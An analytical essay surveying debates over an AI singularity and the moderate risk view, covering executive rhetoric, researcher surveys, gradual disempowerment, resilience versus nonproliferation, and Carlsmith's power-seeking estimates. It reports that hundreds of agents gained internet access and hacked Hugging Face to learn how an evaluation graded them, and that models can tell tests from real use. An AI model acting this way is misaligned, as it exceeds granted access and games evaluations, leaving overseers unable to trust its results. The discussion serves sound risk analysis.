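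In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, that tested another of O'Sullivan's claims, that fear of future catastrophe distracts people from present harm. Participants who read about existential risk became more worried about it but no less worried about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. The experiments don't show how governments divide their time or foundations their money. O'Sullivan has some evidence about governments, since President Biden's 2023 order on AI put its heaviest duties on the developers of very large future models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

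### What the executives wrote

Pérez-Urbina made the most systematic study of how the industry's leaders write about AI. He listed nineteen people with power over how companies fund and build AI, found 32 suitable texts, and chose two by each of the seven people who had written most on the subject. The seven were Altman, Amodei, Andreessen, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, and the investors Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. The fourteen texts date from 2017 to 2025. He left out interviews and short posts, so the sample includes nothing by Musk or Demis Hassabis.

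He was looking for what he calls the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine, an excessive trust in technology as the answer to social problems. He labelled individual sentences that expressed or contradicted it, and counted the labels per thousand words. Central ideas, such as a coming utopia, got a weight of two and lesser ones a weight of one. He also scored responses to criticism, so that dismissing a worry counted for the doctrine and proposing a law or another non-technical remedy counted against it. If P is the total for the doctrine and A the total against, then

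adherence = P − A

balance = min(P, A) / (P + A)

A text with P = 10 and A = 5 has an adherence of 5 and a balance of one third, where one half would mean equal weight on both sides.

Ten of the fourteen texts combined a utopian future with the claim that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. All except Andreessen's manifesto admitted some risk, but they managed it or explained it away in ways that favoured technology. Five of the seven authors became more favourable to the doctrine over time, while Suleyman became less so. Pichai, one of the five, wrote in 2020 about what good regulation would require, and in 2025 about not "stymying innovation". Pérez-Urbina put one of Suleyman's texts and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* in a milder class, benign techno-optimism, because they also rely on laws and institutions.

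Pérez-Urbina warns that, with two texts per author, a change may reflect a different audience rather than a different opinion. More seriously, the scores don't distinguish ideology from accuracy. An executive who rejects a criticism gets a point for the doctrine whether the criticism is true or false. The study is good evidence that these leaders share habits of argument, but judging whether AI will cure a disease still requires clinical trials.

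### Motives on both sides

A belief can be true even if people hold it for bad reasons, so neither criticism can refute a forecast. But motives do affect how much to trust a speaker. Suppose you give AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and the head of an AI company announces that it will. If he would say this 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, his statement should raise your estimate only to 27%. A researcher with nothing to gain might say it 60% of the time when it was true and 10% of the time when it was false. That statement should raise your estimate to 60%.

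The motives behind a claim stop mattering once other people can check the evidence. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after the company's shares began trading, when good news was very valuable to Anthropic. The Lean community certified the proof the next day, after outsiders had checked the code. Outsiders can't check the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of its progress, so suspicion of the company's interests is reasonable there.

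Sceptics also have interests that could bias them. Gebru's institute depends on grants, critics who write books want to sell them, and a professor who has argued for decades that machines can't think has a reputation to protect. They have far less money at stake than AI companies do, but concern for reputation can bias people as much as money does.

Critics also make predictions. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares a text by Yudkowsky's institute MIRI, Andreessen's manifesto and DAIR's research philosophy. MIRI expects extinction unless governments halt AI, and Andreessen expects abundance unless they interfere. DAIR rejects talk of inevitability, yet it expects AI to entrench inequality unless communities resist. All three treat the future as more or less fixed unless people adopt their remedy. One text per group is a small sample. DAIR's prediction is also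 easier to check than the other two, because researchers can already measure bias and working conditions.

### How many people believe it

The largest survey of AI researchers shows that parts of the singularity argument have support well beyond a small sect. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. A year earlier, the same survey had put that date at 2060. This thirteen-year shift in the forecast runs against O'Sullivan's claim that human-level AI always stays about the same distance away.

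The researchers were also asked to imagine that machines did nearly all research. A small majority saw at least a roughly even chance that technological progress would then become more than ten times as fast within five years. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5%.

These forecasts are unreliable. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation instead of every task, the date for a 50% chance moved to 2116, although a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Only about 15% of the people they contacted replied, and people interested in such questions may have been more likely to reply.

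Farrell writes that most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence doubt that current methods will lead to self-improving AGI soon. He probably has in mind a survey that the association published in March 2025, in which 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The respondents were a small part of the membership, and the question was about one method, not about whether AGI is near. The survey also predates the mathematical results of 2026, which may have changed many minds.

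Americans seem to expect powerful machines but not utopia. In a 2023 survey by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, part of a study of 3,500 adults, the median guess was that AGI would arrive in two years, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than people. In August 2024, the Pew Research Center asked 5,410 adults about AI's effect on the country over the next twenty years. Only 17% expected it to be positive, compared with 56% of 1,013 AI experts. Believers in Silicon Valley may therefore differ from the public more in their confidence in a good outcome than in their belief that powerful AI is near.

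### Beliefs that change the outcome

Belief in a singularity can have large effects even if one never comes. In 1948, the sociologist Robert Merton gave the standard example of a self-fulfilling prophecy. If enough customers believe a sound bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails.

O'Sullivan thinks something similar is happening with AI, in what he calls "the manufacture of inevitability". Investors pay for ever larger models because AGI seems near, and young researchers go where the funding is, which leaves less money and fewer researchers for other approaches to AI. Governments hesitate to regulate companies that they think are in a race with China. The prediction that AGI is near may come true because it attracted these resources, whether or not it was accurate when people first made it.

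The comparison with a bank has a limit, though. Panic alone can close a bank, but no amount of belief can build a machine if the methods don't work. Let b be the chance that people give to AGI within ten years, and suppose that the true chance, given everything they do because of that belief, is

p = 0.1 + 0.6b

Hype can speed up AI and still be wrong, as an example with invented numbers shows. If nobody believes in a singularity, its chance p is 10%. That chance rises linearly with b, the average probability people assign to a singularity, and reaches 70% if everyone is certain. Certainty therefore raises the chance but still overestimates it. Belief is accurate only at 25%, because a 25% belief produces a 25% chance. If strong belief also provokes a backlash that lowers p by 0.5b², the accurate belief drops to 20%.

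The backlash is central to Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026). He distinguishes the technological singularity from a "social singularity", a sudden change in society caused by people expecting the technological one. It happens when people react strongly enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it, and it may come before any superhuman machine exists. Jedlička thinks the idea of a singularity could even frighten people into preventing one.

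Jedlička draws on history and sociology to imagine a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the industry, and movements of people who have lost jobs or autonomy to AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters won limits on AI through a strike in 2023, and other opponents have gone on hunger strike or tried to poison training data. Skilled professionals who lose work to AI may be better at organising than the textile workers were. Outcomes would differ between countries, since a strong welfare state might soften the conflict and an authoritarian government might suppress it.

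His paper is conceptual, and he does not give a measure that would show when a social singularity had begun or estimate how likely one is. By his definition, a law such as the proposed American ban on superintelligence might count as one if it passed and companies obeyed it.

Belief in a coming singularity may already have affected American chip policy and, through it, relations with China. Farrell reports, from off-the-record conversations, that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something loosely like Vernor Vinge's singularity, in which AI repeatedly improves itself. He says this was the main reason they denied China the most advanced chips, because a lead of even a couple of years might then become permanent. His account is hard for others to check, and officials also had ordinary military reasons for the restrictions.

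## The moderate position that accepts serious risk without a singularity

People who hold the moderate position think that AI carries serious, possibly catastrophic risk, but they don't assume that a singularity, here meaning an intelligence explosion, is near or likely. They may think one is possible, though their worries don't depend on it.

The table compares their premises with those of singularitarians, utopians and dismissive sceptics, who think AI is mostly hype and no more dangerous than any other faulty product.

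| Premise | Singularitarian | Utopian | Moderate | Dismissive sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Machines can match or beat people at intellectual work | Yes, at nearly all of it | Yes, at nearly all of it | Yes, but unevenly | Only at narrow tasks |
| Self-improvement will cause an intelligence explosion | Yes | Often yes, but not essential | Possible, but not assumed | No |
| AI will transform society | Within years | Within years | Probably over decades | No |
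| The outcome will be good by default | Divided | Yes | No | There will be no great change, good or bad |
| AI could cause a catastrophe | Many say yes | Unlikely, or manageable | Yes | No |
| People should prepare now for severe harm | Yes | Mostly by building faster | Yes | No |

Few people fit one column exactly. Dario Amodei, for example, writes about medicine like a utopian and about danger like a singularitarian. People often confuse moderates with dismissive sceptics because neither group predicts an intelligence explosion, but the two disagree about how much harm a very capable machine could do without one.

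### Which catastrophes need an explosion

The best-known argument for catastrophe, which Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed, depends on an intelligence explosion. If AI went from roughly human to far superhuman ability within days or months, rivals would have no time to catch up with the leading project. That project's AI could then form what Bostrom calls a singleton, a single agency that makes decisions for the whole world.

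Two further theses explain why that might end badly. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that machines with very different goals would want many of the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. In an example credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Both theses might still be true without an intelligence explosion, but rivals could then keep up with the leader, and people could learn from the misbehaviour of weaker systems.

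Other dangers don't require a singularity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. More than a hundred experts contributed to the report, and over thirty countries and international organisations nominated advisers.

Malicious use takes only a capable model and someone who wants to do harm. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* points out that an attacker still faces practical barriers, so nobody knows how much such help raises the real danger. The evidence on hacking is firmer, because AI companies have caught criminals and state-linked groups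 using their tools in real attacks.

Widely used agents can also fail without anyone meaning harm. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. These agents were not superintelligent. If many hospitals, banks and power companies relied on one model with a hidden fault, they could all fail on the same day. Testing may not catch such faults, because models can increasingly tell a test from real use.

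Power could also become concentrated without an intelligence explosion. A ruler needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and clerks, who sometimes refuse. Reliable, obedient machines would remove that check even if they were no cleverer than the people they replaced. An explosion would add to the danger by giving one company or government a much longer lead over its rivals.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

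Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, divides these dangers by how they unfold. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. She compares the accumulative kind to climate change, in which each emission makes little difference but the total may do irreversible damage.

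Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public argument almost impossible. Governments watch everyone, and household devices are easy to hack. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people don't believe official announcements, and governments busy with riots at home can't cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into wars.

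Small increases in separate dangers can add up to a large increase in overall danger. Suppose a country can cope with one major crisis in a year but not two, and that a blackout, a market crash, an epidemic and a disputed election each have a 10% chance of occurring in any year. If they are independent, the chance of two or more in the same year is about 5%. If AI raises each chance to 20%, the chance of two or more rises to about 18%. Doubling the chance of each crisis therefore more than triples the chance of a year the country can't cope with. That chance would be higher still if one crisis could set off another, as in Kasirzadeh's story.

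The story is less gradual than her definition suggests. The attack on the power grids would be a global disaster in any society, and several of the background conditions are disasters too.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a slower process that needs no dramatic trigger. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people deliberately steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because both depend on people's work. A state that needs healthy taxpayers, for example, has a reason to keep them healthy. If AI did the work, that dependence would disappear, and people would have less money and bargaining power to steer with.

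This can happen without anyone planning it or any machine seeking power. A company that insists on human approval for each decision may lose business to one that doesn't. Employers pay wages and payroll taxes for people but not for software. Students stop training for jobs they expect to vanish, which gives employers even more reason to buy machines. Companies that profit from automation can then use the money to influence laws and public opinion. Each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked, so aligning individual systems wouldn't solve the problem.

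Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. American consumers now account for about 70% of spending in their economy. If the economy grew tenfold and their share fell to 14%, they would be twice as rich but would direct a much smaller share of economic activity. Many people might not notice this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

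So far there is little evidence for any of this. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, total employment doesn't seem to have fallen, though demand for beginners in creative jobs has, and initial findings suggest that relying on AI weakens critical thinking. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that most of the work would have to be done after AI is developed, by managing how it enters society and making sure people's needs are still met.

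### How much risk is left without a singularity

An example with invented numbers shows why doubts about the singularity don't settle the question of risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a singularity. If it comes, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and if it doesn't, the chance is 3%. The overall risk is

0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.03 + 0.027 = 5.7%

Almost half of this risk comes from futures without a singularity. Someone who ruled out a singularity would still put the risk of catastrophe at 3%, which most people would consider intolerable in a power station or an airline.

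| Chance of a singularity | Overall risk of catastrophe | Share of that risk without a singularity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 3% | 100% |
| 10% | 5.7% | 47% |
| 50% | 16.5% | 9% |
| 90% | 27.3% | 1% |

The 3% chance of catastrophe without a singularity matters as much as the 10%. If it were only 0.01%, the overall risk in the second row would be about 3%, and nearly all of that risk would disappear for someone who ruled out a singularity. Moderates therefore have to show both that an explosion is unlikely and that misuse, failing agents or a slow loss of influence could be catastrophic.

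### AI as normal technology

In April 2025 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, set out the most influential version of the moderate view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, which they find in both utopian and apocalyptic writing.

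In their main argument, Narayanan and Kapoor divide technical change into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. People and firms then adopt the products, and diffusion through the economy follows. Each stage has its own speed limits. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came decades later, when owners rebuilt factories so that each machine had its own motor and could be placed to suit the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades for similar reasons.

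Bengio and colleagues found that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, and that AI had spread faster than the personal computer. But a hospital that wants AI to help with diagnosis can't adopt it as quickly as a person can start using a chatbot, because the hospital has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes.

The essay's other main idea is to limit the power of AI systems, whatever their ability. A bank can let a highly capable trading program suggest any deal and still cap the amount it can spend, log its actions and require a person to approve large transfers. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on AI lie outside the system and should stay there, so that the system can't remove them by improving its own design. They expect this kind of control to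 make up a growing share of human work. The argument works well for a program that is only clever, but it is weaker for one that can find flaws in the software that enforces the limits, as the agents that hacked Hugging Face did.

According to a summary of the paper, *AI as Normal Technology* predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at forecasting or persuasion. A fair test would compare AI working alone with people using it, because beating unaided people wouldn't contradict the prediction.

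Narayanan and Kapoor have become more cautious about self-improvement. In their September 2025 guide, they wrote that the framework would survive even self-improving AI, and called their thesis "a very weak claim". At a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July 2026, Narayanan defended the thesis as correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement (*What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). He added that he wasn't very worried about this, because no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

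The exception is important because a theory of diffusion based on electricity, which never improved itself, offers little guidance on a technology that does. Four months after the talk, METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had doubled. The estimate doesn't refute the framework, which concerns the gap between ability and effect, and the economic statistics still look ordinary. But faster invention leaves institutions less time to adapt to each change.

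### Resilience instead of restriction

Many readers accept Narayanan and Kapoor's economics but not their confidence about safety. One of them is the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that dangers that surprise even the developers make AI abnormal and justify extraordinary regulation (*The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

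They concede that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company or wait for a regulator. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on resilience, which they define as a system's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm.

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous abilities out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation has partly worked for nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to make, but AI has no equivalent bottleneck. The methods are widely known, and they estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. To enforce nonproliferation, governments would have to license models and restrict what researchers could publish. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure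 extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses ordinary lawmaking.

Narayanan also argues, in slides for the World Bank, that nonproliferation makes shocks more sudden. If a few companies kept strong AI to themselves for three years and someone then found a cheap way to train it, everyone would get three years of progress at once, and hospitals and banks would have had no practice defending against weaker attacks.

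Narayanan and Kapoor's best example comes from computer security, where programs called fuzzers feed strange inputs into other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have found flaws at a superhuman rate for years, and criminals can download the programs as easily as anyone else. Governments didn't ban them, and defenders gained more from them than attackers did because defenders have better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for places that can't afford security experts, such as schools, hospitals, power grids and small government offices. They admit that the spread of viruses on the early internet was painful, and that teenagers brought down some of the largest websites.

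The case is less convincing for biology. Nobody can patch human bodies overnight the way a software company can patch millions of computers. Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations there, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, are meant to prevent attacks. These are good measures, but they look more like nonproliferation than resilience, and they too burden suppliers who have done nothing wrong.

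### Responsible scepticism and lower estimates of risk

Williams calls his view "responsible AI scepticism". He says believers in imminent superintelligence claim that AI will soon automate AI research, that this will quickly produce systems far beyond human ability, and that such systems will transform the world almost at once. Williams accepts the direction of these claims but disputes their speed and scale. He expects slower self-improvement, less powerful and more uneven machines, and more gradual change.

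Like Thorstad, Williams thinks that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, so people should start by giving the believers' forecast a low probability. But that probability can rise quickly. Someone who starts at 2% and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false should move to about 17%. Williams says he knows of no conclusive argument against the believers, and that the chance they are right should weigh heavily in collective decisions.

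The direction of the change matters even if it takes thirty years instead of three. Gradual disempowerment, for instance, would leave people equally powerless whether it took one decade or four. A slower change helps only if people use the extra chances to stop it.

Thorstad is much more sceptical about existential risk. Besides objecting to the explosion itself, he argues that anyone who predicts an existential catastrophe without a singularity has more to prove. They must explain how one AI system could come to dominate the world even though rivals would have time to compete and people would have time to react. They must also show that such a system could end humanity's prospects with ordinary means such as hacking, money and access to weapons. He points out that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of that.

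The argument he has mainly in mind is a 2021 report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who multiplied the chances of six steps up to the year 2070:

| Step, assuming the earlier ones | Carlsmith's estimate |
| --- | --- |
| People can build AI that is highly capable, plans, and understands its situation | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Building it so that it doesn't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building it otherwise | 40% |
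| Some of these systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Together these give about 5%, and no step requires an intelligence explosion. (Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10%.) In a review of the report, Thorstad put the same risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Large as the gap is, six steps with a chance of just under 8% each would produce his number.

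An estimate this low doesn't account for the chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong. If there is even a 1% chance that Thorstad has made a serious mistake and that the right figure is 5%, the risk is at least 0.05%, which is 2,500 times his estimate. His estimate also covers only AI that seeks power, so it excludes the risk of a person using AI to make a virus.

Thorstad also thinks more distant threats are less urgent, because safety research on today's systems may be useless for future ones and later generations will probably be richer and better informed. This is a good argument against planning in detail for superintelligence in 2090, but it doesn't apply to the hacking agents that companies have already built.

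Luciano Floridi disagrees even more with believers in the singularity about the nature of AI, but he still sees reason for concern. He worries that people, having rebuilt their surroundings to suit machines, may adapt themselves to the machines too. He therefore wants AI to be designed and governed so that it treats people as ends and never merely as means, supports their freedom to choose, and does less damage to the environment. These aims leave many details open, but they would be worth pursuing however capable AI becomes.

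Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reach a similar conclusion after reviewing 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support, and much talk of machines as if they were people. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They want researchers to study how AI is built into society now, because any future catastrophe would have to start from there.

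### Objections from believers and dismissers

Some critics doubt that the moderate position is stable. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario. *AI is not normal technology* objects that they move too quickly from claiming that AI's effects arrive gradually to claiming that AI is continuous with past technologies. Tractors had no goals of their own, so keeping them under control didn't require the kind of technical breakthrough that AI may need. A believer in the singularity can add that if AI will help build better AI, whether progress stays steady or becomes an intelligence explosion depends on only a couple of uncertain numbers.

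The world can't follow both courses, as the objection says, but a person can be unsure which it will follow. A farmer who doesn't know whether next summer will be dry stores some water and plants some crops that survive drought, rather than planning for average rainfall. People can likewise favour measures that would help in either case, such as better computer security. Measures that help in one case and do harm in the other are harder to judge. Strict licensing might prevent a disaster if an intelligence explosion is close, but if AI is a normal technology it would mostly protect large companies from competition. Moderates have to weigh such measures by how likely they think each case is, and they can't expect to agree.

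Believers' stronger objection to resilience is that it fails if change is sudden. Suppose that after a laboratory develops a new hacking ability, attackers get it within six months, but a hospital needs nine months to fix the weakness it exploits. The hospital is then exposed for three months. It is exposed a quarter of the time if such abilities appear once a year, and all the time if they appear every three months.

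A three-month delay in release would close the gap in this example, at least until progress sped up further. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and that restricting access may help in the short run. The practical disagreement is therefore about how long a restriction can last and what people do in the meantime. Neither restriction nor resilience would help much against an intelligence explosion that took a few weeks, so Kasirzadeh also wants central oversight of the most advanced AI.

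Sceptics object mainly to the gradual scenarios. Jedlička complains that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe only feedback that makes things worse. In their scenarios, people hardly resist the slide towards disaster, although workers and voters have often resisted technologies that harmed them. Humanity has also recovered from most past collapses. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected than past civilisations, citing COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections helped scientists develop vaccines within a year, and most economies recovered.

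Jedlička is right that resistance makes the worst outcomes less likely, but that resistance may weaken. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If machines can do the work, a strike does the employer little harm, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies has less to fear from unhappy workers. People would have the most power to resist before they lost their jobs, when the danger was hardest to see. Nobody has shown how likely they would be to act in time.

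Other critics share O'Sullivan's complaint that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harm. Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* that panic about rogue minds and utopian hype both misdirect public concern. When reporters call the Hugging Face break-in the work of "rogue" agents, for example, readers may forget to ask who set up the test and why its barriers failed. Bareis and colleagues likewise criticise laws framed around models that don't yet exist.

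The accumulative view partly answers this objection, because it treats present harms as steps towards larger ones. A government that limits surveillance of its citizens today also makes it harder for a future ruler to seize power. But justifying every protection this way would be a mistake. If a program wrongly stops someone's disability payments, that is reason enough to fix it, even if the error has nothing to do with the collapse of civilisation.

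### What each version would do now

Bengio and colleagues call the problem all these writers face an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. The group makes no policy recommendations. It thinks AI progress could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically by 2030.

The invented numbers can help in deciding how to divide effort between the two kinds of risk. With a 10% chance of a singularity, halving the risk from one would cut the overall risk by 1.5 percentage points, and halving the other risks would cut it by 1.35 points. Someone who accepts those numbers should want both measures, unless one costs much more than the other. With a 50% chance of a singularity, the first measure would cut the overall risk by ten times as much as the second.

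Narayanan and Kapoor would spend first on defences for hospitals, schools and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and screening of DNA orders. They would oppose a general licence for AI models. They also support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers, as do many people who don't see AI as a normal technology. Yet they report that the US federal government has taken no concrete action on these measures, and they blame a system in which too many people can block a decision. The same problem weakens their own plan, since resilience needs cooperation from far more people than a ban does.

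Kasirzadeh would add a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks that could spread from one bank to another. She would combine this with emergency plans and international monitoring of advanced AI, so her programme would accept more central control than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Floridi and Bareis's group would focus more on how companies and public agencies already use AI, whatever it might become.

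Thorstad disagrees with Kulveit's group about how urgent it is to arrange for the profits of AI to be shared. Some writers have proposed a windfall clause, by which companies promise to give away profits above a very high level. Thorstad considers such proposals important, but thinks they become less urgent if growth will be slower than singularitarians expect. The argument from gradual disempowerment suggests instead that people should negotiate the terms early, while companies still need their labour and governments still need their taxes.

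Williams doesn't think sceptics should plan as if the believers were certainly wrong, and Narayanan's exception for recursive self-improvement leads to much the same conclusion. If self-improvement could break the pattern his advice depends on, governments need to know when it begins. Companies could help by publishing the measurements of their own research that Anthropic has proposed. This would give some warning if AI turned out not to be a normal technology, and would be only a small burden if it was one.
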